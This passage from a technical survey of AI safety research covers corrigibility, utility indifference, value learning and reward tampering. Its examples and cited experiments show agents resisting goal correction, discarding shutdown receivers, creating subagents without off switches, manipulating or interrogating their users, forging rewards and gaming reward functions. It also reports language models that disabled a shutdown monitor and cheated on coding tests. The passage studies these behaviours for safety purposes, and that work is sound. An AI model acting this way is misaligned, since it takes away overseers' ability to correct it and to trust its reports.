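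The example is sound, but the conclusion goes further than it supports. A value learner needs uninfluenceability to protect the choice among reward functions, but uninfluenceability doesn't test whether those functions are good. The name can mislead, since an agent with uninfluenceable learning may still influence its teacher a great deal. The same commenter also suggested that designers look for ways to constrain the agent's actual surroundings before relying on the agent's beliefs about them. For the forum bot, that could mean not letting it write its own messages.

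### Learning that people can change as it runs

Recent work gives designers more reason to build agents that learn their goals while they act. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind produces catastrophic results unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Their theory assumes designers specify the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment.

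One remedy Marklund and colleagues propose is to keep updating the objective during use. The designer could give feedback on the agent's actions, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could pick up further clues from the environment. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. The 2020 results provide one condition to check, because an agent that acts while it learns can affect all three sources of information by choosing what the designer sees, which questions to ask and which clues to look for.

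People's preferences may change in response to the agent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for this situation and finds that each may permit undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be practical. An uninfluenceable learning process avoids this problem only by fixing in advance whose preferences count and under what circumstances.

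Hudson uses a different counterfactual to keep an agent's goal open to change. The agent scores each action by the reward it would expect if it could refuse all goal updates at no cost, and receives a small bonus for accepting them. It therefore has no reason to prevent an update. Hudson's method addresses whether the agent lets people replace its goal, while the counterfactual of Armstrong and colleagues addresses which goal the agent tries to learn.

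Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, which makes their own solution hard to combine with later changes. The drone, for example, can influence whether its programmers rewrite its evidence rule, because they will decide partly based on what they see it do. To rule this out, designers would have to specify the whole process rigorously before switching the agent on, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues left it to later research to determine whether an "almost unriggable" process could be easier to specify and still let people change it.

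## Can the incentive to steer the learning be removed by design?

For uninfluenceable learning, designers must decide before switching the agent on where the evidence about its goal will come from. Two other methods instead change how the agent chooses its actions. Armstrong's value-change indifference adjusts the agent's score so that a change of goal leaves its expected score the same. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning forbids any action after which the agent's forecast of its reward would conflict with its beliefs about the right utility function. Both remove the incentive they target, at least in theory. But an indifferent agent has no reason to look after the equipment that lets people change its goal, and the proof for value reinforcement learning covers only an agent that acts once.

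### Compensation for a change of goal

Armstrong's idea began with off switches. Some people had suggested making an AI believe that nobody would press its off switch. Armstrong objected that "nobody will press the switch" is hard to define in basic terms, and that giving a very capable system false beliefs could have unpredictable effects. He proposed adjusting its values instead, so that it values being switched off and staying on equally. LessWrong's *utility indifference* calls his original report the first technical proposal, though an unsuccessful one, for any part of the correction problem.

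Designers could try to balance the two outcomes by hand. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public presses a button that makes petrol cars worth −2. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby to move the button press earlier or later. If electric cars are worth 1.5 each after the press, the agent lobbies to delay it. If they are worth 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier press, and if they are worth exactly 2, it doesn't lobby. But designers would have to find that value before starting the factory, because the agent could lobby over any value they chose later.

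Armstrong's method makes the agent calculate the balance itself when the change arrives. Suppose the agent has been maximizing u and receives an authorized signal to adopt v. Its utility function becomes

$$U = v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u) + C$$

Here u → v means that the signal gets through, and u → u means that a random device on the channel permanently blocks it. Designers make blocking extremely unlikely, but because it can happen, the agent has a definite case in which its goal would have stayed the same. C contains the constants left over from earlier changes.

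The term E(u | u → u) gives the agent the utility it would have expected under its old goal, so it has no reason to prevent the change. The term −E(v | u → v) subtracts the utility it expects under the new goal, so it also has no reason to cause the change.

Suppose the sandwich drone values deliveries to the house and expects to score 0.9 if its goal never changes. Its programmers are about to send it the office function, on which it expects to score 0.6.

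| What the drone does | Expected score if the signal arrives |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Persuades the programmers to send an easier function, worth 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Uses up 0.01 of house-delivery value trying to jam its radio, and fails | 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.89 = 0.89 |

If the jamming works, the drone keeps the house function and also scores 0.89, so it leaves the radio alone. After the change, both expectations are fixed, so the drone can raise its score only by doing well on v, and it flies to the office.

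Armstrong proved that an agent with this rule acts purely for u before the change and purely for v afterward, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The agent is also indifferent to which new goal it receives. The proof assumes that the utility the agent can achieve is bounded.

One of his lemmas shows that acting "purely for u" can lead to strange behaviour. Suppose the drone can fly to the house now, for a score of 0.8, or wait an hour for calmer weather, for 0.9. It knows the office function will arrive in half an hour, but it still waits, because its compensation depends on the score it would have got with an unchanged goal. When the office function arrives, the drone gives up on the house without ever having gone there. Just before the ban, Holtman's factory agent similarly stops production to improve a petrol line it will never use.

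The indifferent drone also lacks the value learner's reason to ask questions, and it won't give up anything to receive a better goal. Adding a separate preference for learning, as Armstrong suggests, would disturb its indifference, though designers could calculate by how much.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, examined a version of this method for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent chooses an action, sees whether anyone presses the button, and acts again. If nobody presses it, the agent maximizes its normal utility function. If somebody does, it maximizes a shutdown function plus a correction with the same two parts as Armstrong's.

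They proved that this agent won't accept any loss of normal utility to change the chance of a button press. But for the same reason, it won't accept any loss to keep its ability to shut down. Their example is an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. If making the machines obey a shutdown command takes even a little extra computing time, the agent leaves that feature out.

The drone shows where the loss disappears from the calculation. Suppose it can drop a spare battery that it would need to reach the office. The lighter load raises its expected score on the house function from 0.9 to 0.901, but its expected score on the office function falls from 0.6 to 0. If the office function then arrives, the total is

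$$0 - 0 + 0.901 = 0.901$$

The amount subtracted for v falls by exactly as much as v does, so only the gain of 0.001 remains and the drone drops the battery. Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says indifference requires this.

For the same reason, the drone would discard its radio receiver to save weight, or build a second drone without one. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version preserves shutdown behavior, but that it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. But Armstrong himself concedes that the agent might have no motive to preserve its updating machinery and could create subagents that lack it. His theorem supports this, since an agent acting purely for u has no use for a receiver that only helps v.

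The version that Soares and colleagues studied also gives the agent a reason to "manage the news". Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. When the button is pressed, the agent is compensated with the utility it would expect given that the button isn't pressed. Once the arm exists, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the compensation is 10. Building the arm is therefore worth 10 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after any disappointing result, so that people would shut it down.

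How the compensation is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that gives the agent, on shutdown, the utility it expects once it has already reached the button. That agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids the button, or by turning itself into an agent without one. The paper suggests giving the agent the utility it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

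### Later versions of indifference

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) extended the method to agents that plan over many steps. In its example, a robot gives out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot loses a point if it asks for ID, or if an occasional human check catches it in a mistake, and gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A robot that maximizes the total gives everybody a wristband. This earns 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough. If the robot instead has one goal at the door and another at the bar, with compensation for the switch, it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough and later serves everyone with a wristband.

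They also found that an agent could delete the compensation without gaining or losing anything. They suggested subtracting slightly less than the value of the new goal, so that the agent has a small incentive to keep the compensation. The agent would then probably still behave as intended.

In a 2019 paper, Holtman tries to repair the neglect that Soares and colleagues identified. The paper attributes part of their result to a "Platonic" model of the agent, in which the utility function exists outside the world and nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. When Holtman put the reward function inside the simulated world, the factory agent protected its instructions for what to do after the button press by refusing edits that would have changed that behavior.

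However, protecting the instructions doesn't protect the tools for carrying them out. In another simulation, the factory would lose its ability to build electric cars at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car. The compensated agent did not give up the car and built nothing from then on. Holtman then added a large penalty that applied whenever the agent could no longer score at least 5 on the post-ban goal, and the agent gave up the car. The same penalty made it choose a stoppable subagent to run a second assembly line. The penalty did not have this effect when the subagent made only engines, because the post-ban goal counts only finished cars.

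This remedy suits a shutdown button better than a value learner, because designers must know the later goal to write the penalty, and the designers of a value learner don't know it. An agent can also be bribed to delete the compensation, as Holtman's agent was with six petrol cars, after which it began lobbying.

The new version reduced the incentive to manage the news. When Holtman let the agents build a button-pressing arm and gamble, the agent with the older correction gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent never gambled at odds worse than even, because it calculates the compensation after it knows the result. It could still build the arm when the odds were good, unless building it used up resources.

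In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) designed an agent whose goal people can replace repeatedly through an input terminal. The agent recalculates its compensation at each replacement, and in the simulated factory it never lobbied, no matter how effective lobbying was. Holtman proves that the agent always takes the action it would take if its current goal were permanent, but lists some familiar dangers as unresolved: the agent might dismantle the terminal for spare parts, build subagents without one, or get rid of equipment its current goal doesn't need.

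Hudson takes another approach to the problem of successors. In the basic design, an agent scores its actions as if it could refuse updates at no cost. The extension scores them as if the agent could also refuse updates to every agent it creates, and adds a penalty for creating agents that resist correction. The penalty is larger than anything such an agent could add to the score, so the agent has a motive to avoid creating one, which indifference does not provide. However, Hudson assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents and leaves a full definition to later work.

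Hudson also tested the basic design. In a small grid world, agents had to disable an unauthorized shutdown signal while leaving the authorized one working. The agent with this design usually did, while agents trained by the standard methods almost never did. In another test, three language models had to pass coding tests they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor threatened to shut them down for cheating. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told to pass the tests, and 1% of the time when told to pursue the transformed version of that goal. They cheated about as often with the transformed goal, since the method makes an agent accept correction without improving its original goal. The models received the goal as an instruction, so the test doesn't show what training on it would do.

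### Rewards as evidence

Everitt and Hutter started from a different problem, wireheading. In value reinforcement learning, a reward is evidence about the right utility function. If the customer gives a delivery to the house a rating of 1, the drone concludes that the right function assigns 1 to that delivery.

Let B be the agent's forecast of what will happen, including its sensor's reports, and C its beliefs about which utility function is right. If action a may lead to state s and a reported reward r, the value of the action is

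$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

This looks like a value learner, because the agent averages over utility functions after updating on the evidence. But when it sees r in state s, it rules out every function that doesn't give s a value of exactly r. All the remaining functions have u(s) = r, so their average is r too:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} r\, B(r \mid s)$$

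This is the expected reward, so Everitt and Hutter conclude that the unconstrained agent, which will forge its ratings and then treat them as genuine, is no better than an ordinary reward maximizer at avoiding wireheading.

This is why their chess agent loses on purpose. It starts with 2/3 confidence in the function that scores a loss at −1 and 1/3 in the one that scores a loss at 1. If it loses and fixes its sensor to report 1, its updated confidence in the less likely function is

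$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1} = 1$$

The rigged loss is therefore worth 1, against 0 for the neutral position.

### The consistency constraint

The repair limits which actions the agent may consider. An action is allowed only if, in every state s it might lead to and for every reward r,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The left side is the agent's probability that its sensor will report r. The right side is its probability that the correct utility function assigns r to that state. Everitt and Hutter call actions that pass this test consistency-preserving.

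| Plan | Chance the sensor reports 1 | Chance the right value is 1 | Allowed? | Value without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1/3 | No | 1 |
| Lose, sensor swaps 1 and −1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | 1/3 |

The best allowed plan is the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter list swapping 1 and −1 among the kinds of tampering that pass the test. But by their definition, the swap passes in the neutral position, where it has no effect, and fails after a loss. If it passed after a loss, the agent would prefer a loss with swapped rewards, worth 1/3, to the neutral position.

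The no-wireheading theorem follows in one step. Agreement between the forecast and the beliefs guarantees a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, so the agent's present weights can stand in for its expected later ones. For allowed actions, the value therefore reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The reported reward no longer appears in the formula. The agent compares states of the world using its current beliefs about the right utility function, so it gains nothing from a forged report.

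Everitt and Hutter explain why an agent that acts repeatedly shouldn't be built to maximize this last formula directly. If C never changed, the agent would never learn, but if C changed after each reward, the agent's goal would change at each step, giving the current agent a reason to stop the learning. The constrained agent still judges outcomes by its updated beliefs, and the constraint only ensures that it can't expect to push those beliefs in a particular direction.

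The constraint has a practical advantage over a list of forbidden actions because it only requires the agent to compare two of its own probabilities. Designers don't have to predict which limb movements will corrupt a sensor, or find the sensor in the agent's model of the world.

### The 20-state experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in an environment with 20 states, each pairing one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the reward sensor. The sensor could report rewards accurately, reverse the sign of every reward, always report −3, or always report 3. The agents had ten candidate utility functions and could move directly to any state.

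The reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor read 3. The constrained agent first had to work out how much initial weight to give each of the ten candidate functions. It looked for the weights that would produce its reward forecasts in two states where the designers knew the sensor was accurate, and it recovered them accurately. Under most settings, the constraint then allowed it to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

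This is a useful check that the constraint can be computed and does not forbid everything, but it is weak evidence about a realistic agent. Everitt and Hutter built the reward forecasts from a known set of weights on the same ten functions, so a matching set of beliefs existed. The agent also knew exactly which state each action would produce.

### What the proof assumes

The model covers one action and one reward. The agent updates its beliefs when the reward arrives, but it never acts on what it has learned. Everitt and Hutter describe an extension to repeated choices as the natural next step, and it could bring new problems. For example, the drone might switch off the consistency check today, while its ratings are still genuine, and forge them tomorrow. A check that covers only the next reward would allow the drone to switch it off. Hibbard warned that an agent working under constraints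 has a reason to remove them, and that warning would then apply.

Soares and colleagues object more generally to designs of this type, which they compare to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They argue that designers should build an agent that never has the harmful incentive. The objection has some force here, since without the constraint the agent would value an action only by its expected reward. But the constraint avoids their main complaint about penalties, because it doesn't depend on recognizing particular kinds of deception. In the one-step model, the agent has no profitable forgery to find among the allowed actions.

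The theorem also requires that the two sets of probabilities agree whenever the sensor is honest, and that at least one action passes the test. Exact agreement is hard to achieve when a machine learns its beliefs from data. If the drone's forecast of its ratings is wrong by one percentage point everywhere, the drone has no allowed actions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how far designers can loosen the test before forgery becomes worthwhile again. With ten candidate functions and seven possible rewards, two honest states were enough to set the beliefs, but they don't know how to do the same for an infinite set of candidates.

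They also assume that the sensor stays reliable unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. This is reasonable for elaborate forgeries, because an agent with nothing to gain won't make the effort to produce them. But the assumption fails if a rival hacks the drone's ratings, or if a fault in the app turns every rating into a 5. In both cases, the agent would treat the false reports as evidence about what the customer wants.

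The set of candidate utility functions can also undermine the result. Suppose one candidate assigns each state whatever reward the sensor reports there. This function is consistent with every possible report, genuine or forged, so no reward can rule it out. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions will start with too little weight to affect the agent's choices, but if they don't, designers have to exclude them.

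### What designers supply, and what they get

The two repairs ask for different things because they protect different kinds of openness.

| | Value-change indifference | Value reinforcement learning with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Designers supply | An authorized channel for new goals, and an agent that can estimate its score under the old and new goals | A set of candidate utility functions, with starting weights that match the agent's reward forecasts |
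| The agent gains nothing by | Blocking, hastening or choosing a change of goal | Forging the rewards it learns from |
| Still missing | A reason to seek better values or to maintain the channel | A proof for repeated choices, and a reason to accept a corrected evidence rule |

Value-change indifference lets people correct the agent from outside. They don't have to justify the new goal by any rule the agent already has, so they can fix a mistake in its values or send a new function when the customer gives up meat. But they have to work out the new goal themselves. Armstrong describes making the agent converge on desirable values as the much bigger part of the problem.

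Value reinforcement learning addresses the other kind of openness, in which the agent narrows down a fixed but unknown target. It assumes that one true utility function produces all the honest rewards, so it does not allow for a customer whose tastes change. Everitt and Hutter also leave open whether their agent would accept correction. If its designers left the office out of the set of candidates, the consistency constraint would give the drone no reason to let them add it.

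## How are these designs related to reward tampering?

Reward tampering occurs when an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. Each of Dewey's two designs prevents one kind of tampering but allows another. An observation-utility maximizer gains nothing by replacing its reward function, but it may gain by falsifying the function's input. A value learner that steers the evidence about its goal is tampering with feedback. These categories come from Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper on reward tampering, revised in 2021. The paper also shows how to use a diagram of causes and effects to find an agent's reasons to tamper.

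### Tampering and gaming

The 2019 version sorts tampering by the part of the process that the agent influences:

- In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns events into rewards. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to redefine the score.
- In feedback tampering, the agent influences the human feedback that trains the reward function. It might stop the user from giving feedback while it exploits a mistake, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that makes reward easier to earn.
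- In input tampering, the agent falsifies the information that the reward function receives. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived, and stop driving.

The 2021 revision treats feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering. A reward function that a user keeps updating is the output of a learning process whose input is the user's feedback.

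In reward gaming, by contrast, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing any part of the process. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent earned more reward by circling past the same targets and crashing into other boats than by trying to win the race. Another agent, playing Road Runner, let itself die at the end of the first level to avoid playing the harder second one. The sandwich drone is gaming its reward when it delivers lunch to an empty house because its function rewards deliveries there, but it is tampering when it rewrites the function to reward staying at the depot.

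The boundary between tampering and gaming is not sharp. Everitt and colleagues also count input tampering as a form of gaming, since a better reward function would have detected the fake input. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) instead classify faked observations as wireheading. They conjecture that wireheading and gaming are the only two ways an agent's goals can depart from its designers' goals.

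Whether a change counts as tampering also depends on what the designers intended. A customer who edits the drone's reward function after a bad delivery is correcting it, but the drone would be tampering if it made the same edit. The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem doesn't include this distinction, so designers have to add it by specifying which part of the world is the reward function and under what conditions it may change. One reader objected that real actions don't come with such labels. Everitt replied that the labels are only for analyzing the agent, and that his main remedy works without them as long as the agent can consult its current reward function.

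### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of nodes. Squares are the agent's decisions, circles are events, and diamonds are the rewards it tries to maximize. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it gains only by influencing what lies upstream of its rewards. To find out whether it might want to influence something, we look for a path of arrows that runs from a decision through that thing to a reward. A drone that maximizes ratings has at least two such paths:

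$$\text{action} \to \text{where the sandwich is} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{reward function} \to \text{reward}$$

The designers want the drone to use the upper path. The lower one is tampering.

Some paths reach the reward only through the agent's own later decisions. Suppose the drone can climb to get a better wind reading before it picks a route. The reading affects the reward only by affecting which route the drone picks, so the drone has an incentive to make the reading informative and would gain nothing by falsifying it. If a path reaches the reward without passing through a later decision by the agent, the agent may have an incentive to control what lies on that path. Everitt and colleagues look for tampering on paths of this second kind.

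An incentive requires a path, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that whenever a diagram with one decision contains such a path, at least one model that fits the diagram gives the agent a reason to control the variables on it. The proof builds a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it, so the agent's utility equals its decision. Other models with the same arrows may give the agent no such reason. For instance, an agent can't gain by changing its reward function if that function already gives every state the maximum reward.

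*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that can rewire its reward to a value higher than any it could earn without rewiring. The policy that maximizes total reward is then to rewire whenever possible, whatever the agent believes about its surroundings.

These results concern what would benefit an ideal agent, so they don't establish what a particular agent intended by its actions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention separately from such benefits but finds that both require the same kind of path.

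Majha and colleagues used diagrams to predict how agents would behave, then simulated them. The agents approximated AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, in square grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide. Each grid had an honest source of reward and a blue tile that corrupted some part of the process. In one version, the tile fixed the reward signal at about 10<sup>16</sup>, far more than the agent could earn honestly. In others, it changed the reward function or filled the agent's view with fake gold. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, but weaker ones sometimes did not.

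The diagrams also show when faking observations is useless. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, no arrow runs from the agent's observations to its reward, so the agent gains nothing by faking what it observes. In any real machine, the reward function has to work from observations, so the arrow is there and the agent has an incentive to fake them.

### Dewey's designs on the map

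A standard reward maximizer at step k scores a possible future by

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t)$$

where S<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at step t and Θ<sub>t</sub> is the reward function in force at that step. The agent's actions can change Θ<sub>t</sub>, which creates the tampering path. Everitt and colleagues trace the remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 paper on Gödel machines, the self-rewriting programs mentioned earlier. The agent scores every future step with the function it has now:

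$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

The agent might do better if Θ<sub>k</sub> were different, but Θ<sub>k</sub> was set before the agent chose its action, so the action cannot affect it. Everitt and colleagues call this approach current-reward-function optimization. Dewey's observation-utility maximizer avoids rewriting its goal in the same way.

In a footnote, however, they apply Dewey's term to a different feature, the reward's dependence on the whole history of actions and observations. They discuss this feature as a remedy for input tampering. If a deterministic policy reliably completes the task, designers could write a function that gives reward only for following that policy, as in the construction that lets an observation-utility maximizer copy any agent. In one of their gridworlds, the function would reward the agent for stepping up, then right, then stopping. They acknowledge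 that anyone able to write such a function could more easily program the policy directly.

Rewards based on history do not stop an agent from changing its reward function, because the original function can't penalize anything once a new one replaces it. Dewey's design avoids this problem because the agent also uses its current function to score future outcomes.

To place the value learner on the map, we have to split its observations into two parts. Armstrong does this in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, which translates between his account of learning processes and the tampering diagrams. One part is the state, which the agent scores. The other is data about how to score it. For the drone, the location of the sandwich is the state and the customer's texts are data. The evidence rule turns the data into a reward function, so a drone that words its question to get a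 convenient answer uses the path

$$\text{action} \to \text{data} \to \text{reward function} \to \text{reward}$$

This is feedback tampering. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested how the two conditions on learning might translate. The agent's influence on the data never changes the reward function if the process is uninfluenceable, but if the process is merely unriggable, it may change the reward function in individual cases as long as the changes cancel out on average.

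| Design | Reason to change its reward function | Reason to steer feedback | Reason to fake inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | Yes | Yes, if feedback sets its rewards | Yes |
| Observation-utility maximizer | No | None, since it doesn't learn its goal | If its function gives credit for fakes |
| Value learner | No | Possible, unless learning is uninfluenceable | If its candidates give credit for fakes |

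A numerical example from the 2019 version shows how an agent can gain by tampering with feedback. The agent can gather rocks or diamonds for a user who wants only one of the two. An expert who always tells the truth has just said "diamond". There is also a fool who always says "rock". The agent has two actions left. Gathering a rock always succeeds, and gathering a diamond succeeds 25% of the time.

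If the reward follows the latest feedback, trying for diamonds twice is worth 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then gathering a rock is worth 1, so the agent asks the fool. An agent that scores the future with the reward function it has when it plans gives this plan a 0, because that function rewards only diamonds. An agent that knows the fool's answers carry no information also gives the plan a 0.

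An agent might also tamper with its own beliefs. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for believing that a room is tidy might edit the memory that stores this belief. Majha and colleagues think it unclear whether even an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly would avoid this. According to the 2019 tampering paper, the agents it studies choose actions based on what they now believe the future will be like, not on what they expect to believe later. A robot that plans this way predicts that editing its memory will leave the room dirty. This argument applies to the whole agent, including its model of the world. But if designers train one component to choose actions by their predicted reward under a separate world model, that component may learn to exploit errors in the model. Everitt and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than other tampering, because an agent that plans with false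 predictions usually becomes ineffective.

### Four agents among rocks and diamonds

Scoring the future with the present function leaves open what the agent does when it expects that function to change. Everitt and colleagues compare the options in a gridworld, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

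The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the settings should be 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks instead. Two tiles in the grid hold the settings, and stepping on one switches its value between 1 and −1. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. The designers want the agent neither to avoid the user nor to change the settings itself.

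| Agent | What it does | Does it let the user correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | Sets both values to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds | No |
| Current-function agent that plans for changes | Avoids the user and the settings, and gathers rocks | No |
| Current-function agent that ignores changes | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and gathers diamonds | Yes, but it doesn't seek correction |
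| Direct learner | Goes to the user at once, then gathers diamonds | Yes, if it considers the user a reliable source |

With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the reward maximizer gets 3 at every step from its altered reward function, whereas the intended function would give it −1.

Omohundro described the agent that plans for changes to its reward function. It foresees that if it visits the user, its later self will clear the rocks away to make room for diamonds. That outcome scores badly under its current function, so it walks around the user. The agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function, but the function it protects is wrong.

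The agent that ignores changes chooses each action as if it would always pursue its present goal, so it sees no disadvantage in passing the user, who stands next to its starting square on the direct way to the rocks. The user corrects its reward function, and from then on it pursues diamonds. The agent accepts correction here because it predicts its own future wrongly, but the same error left the self-modifying chess player at risk of damaging its goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between these agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

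A designer may make this choice without noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, naturally plan for changes. Q-learning, which instead assumes the agent will take the action it currently estimates to be best, may ignore them.

Neither agent prepares for a goal it doesn't have yet. If the correction comes late, the agent that ignores changes may spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then as many pushing them out again. The direct learner avoids this waste because it treats the user's wishes as something it has to learn.

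The starting function affects what such an experiment can test. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes a similar gridworld where the starting function correctly rewarded diamonds, but agents could change the rule by pushing words around. The standard agent changed it to reward rocks, which were more plentiful, and earned more reward. The current-function agent learned separate estimates for rocks and diamonds, acted on the estimate for whichever object the current rule rewarded, and did much better at collecting diamonds. This is good evidence that the remedy prevents an agent from spoiling a correct goal. The later gridworld is a harder case because preserving the starting function there means gathering rocks.

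Even the claim that a current-function agent won't inflate its reward function needs some assumptions:

- The function must be private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can read it, the agent may change it to win their cooperation, like the drone that adopts a concern for gardens so that residents let it pass.
- The function must score states of the world and not its own future contents.
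- For an agent that plans for changes, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it to see how the user reacts and learn something useful from the reaction.

An agent that ignores changes doesn't need the last assumption, because it plans as if its later selves will never look at their reward functions. Everitt and colleagues expect many real settings won't fully satisfy these conditions.

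### What a direct learner wants from its user

The direct learner in the gridworld is a value learner. Its designers derived its evidence rule from a joint distribution over what the user wants and what the user will say, and it never treats the user's data as its goal. Everitt and colleagues put cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in this class, in which a person knows the reward function and the machine tries to maximize it while learning about it from the person's actions.

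The design fails if a programmer takes the small but tempting shortcut of scoring every simulated future with the agent's best guess of the user's wishes from the data so far. This produces a current-function agent that ignores changes and has no reason to visit the user. The drone made the same mistake earlier when it judged the value of asking by its present weights.

Everitt and colleagues claim that a direct learner's only reason to influence the user's data is to make the data more informative about the intended reward function. The claim requires three assumptions, each of which removes an arrow from the diagram.

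Under two conditions, an agent can want its data only as information. The first is that the data affect the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose a text reading "office" goes to a delivery drone and also to a porter, who then opens the office gate. The drone may want that text because an open gate makes the delivery easier. The second is that the reward does not depend on the data themselves. If the customer's utility function gives value to sending a cheerful message, the drone has a reason to get one by any available means. When both conditions hold, the data can affect the reward only through the drone's own later decisions.

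The remaining assumption is that the intended reward function has no direct effect on how the world develops, which ensures that the data are informative only about that function. This is hard to satisfy when the user is part of the world. A customer who wants lunch at the office will probably walk there, so a text about lunch is also evidence about where the customer will be. The drone might then ask about lunch in order to predict who will be on the pavement. Although this seems harmless, it gives the drone a reason to influence the data, the kind of reason the claim was meant to rule out.

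Even if all three assumptions hold, the agent may go too far to get informative data, for example by forcefully interrogating its user. Interrogation lies on the permitted path because better answers lead to better decisions. A milder example is a drone that texts the customer every ten seconds for the same reason.

The claim also doesn't protect an agent that misreads its data because its designers supplied the wrong likelihood, the formula that links the data to what the user wants. In the example with the expert and the fool, the right formula treats the fool's answers as uninformative. Suppose the designers instead enter that the expert is right 90% of the time and the fool 99%. After the expert says "diamond", the agent is 90% sure of diamonds. If the fool then says "rock", its confidence in rocks becomes

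$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.92$$

The agent has made an honest mistake. It would not seek out the fool, because the same formula leads it to expect that the fool will probably say "diamond". With two actions left, it assigns a value of 0.45 to trying for diamonds twice and about 0.32 to asking the fool first.

The agent steers again if its forecast no longer matches the formula. Suppose it learns from experience that the fool always says "rock", but the designers' formula still sets its confidence. Asking the fool and gathering a rock is now worth 0.92, so the agent asks. The same mismatch between forecast and evidence rule made earlier value learners steer.

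More data may not fix a wrong formula. Everitt and colleagues note that when tampering can corrupt feedback, it is sometimes impossible in principle to work out what the user wanted. They suggest making the agent ignore possible changes to its learning process, just as another design ignores possible changes to its reward function. The agent would still plan for what it might learn, but it would have no reason to stop the user from replacing the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace that process with one that simply outputs the present reward function.

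### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

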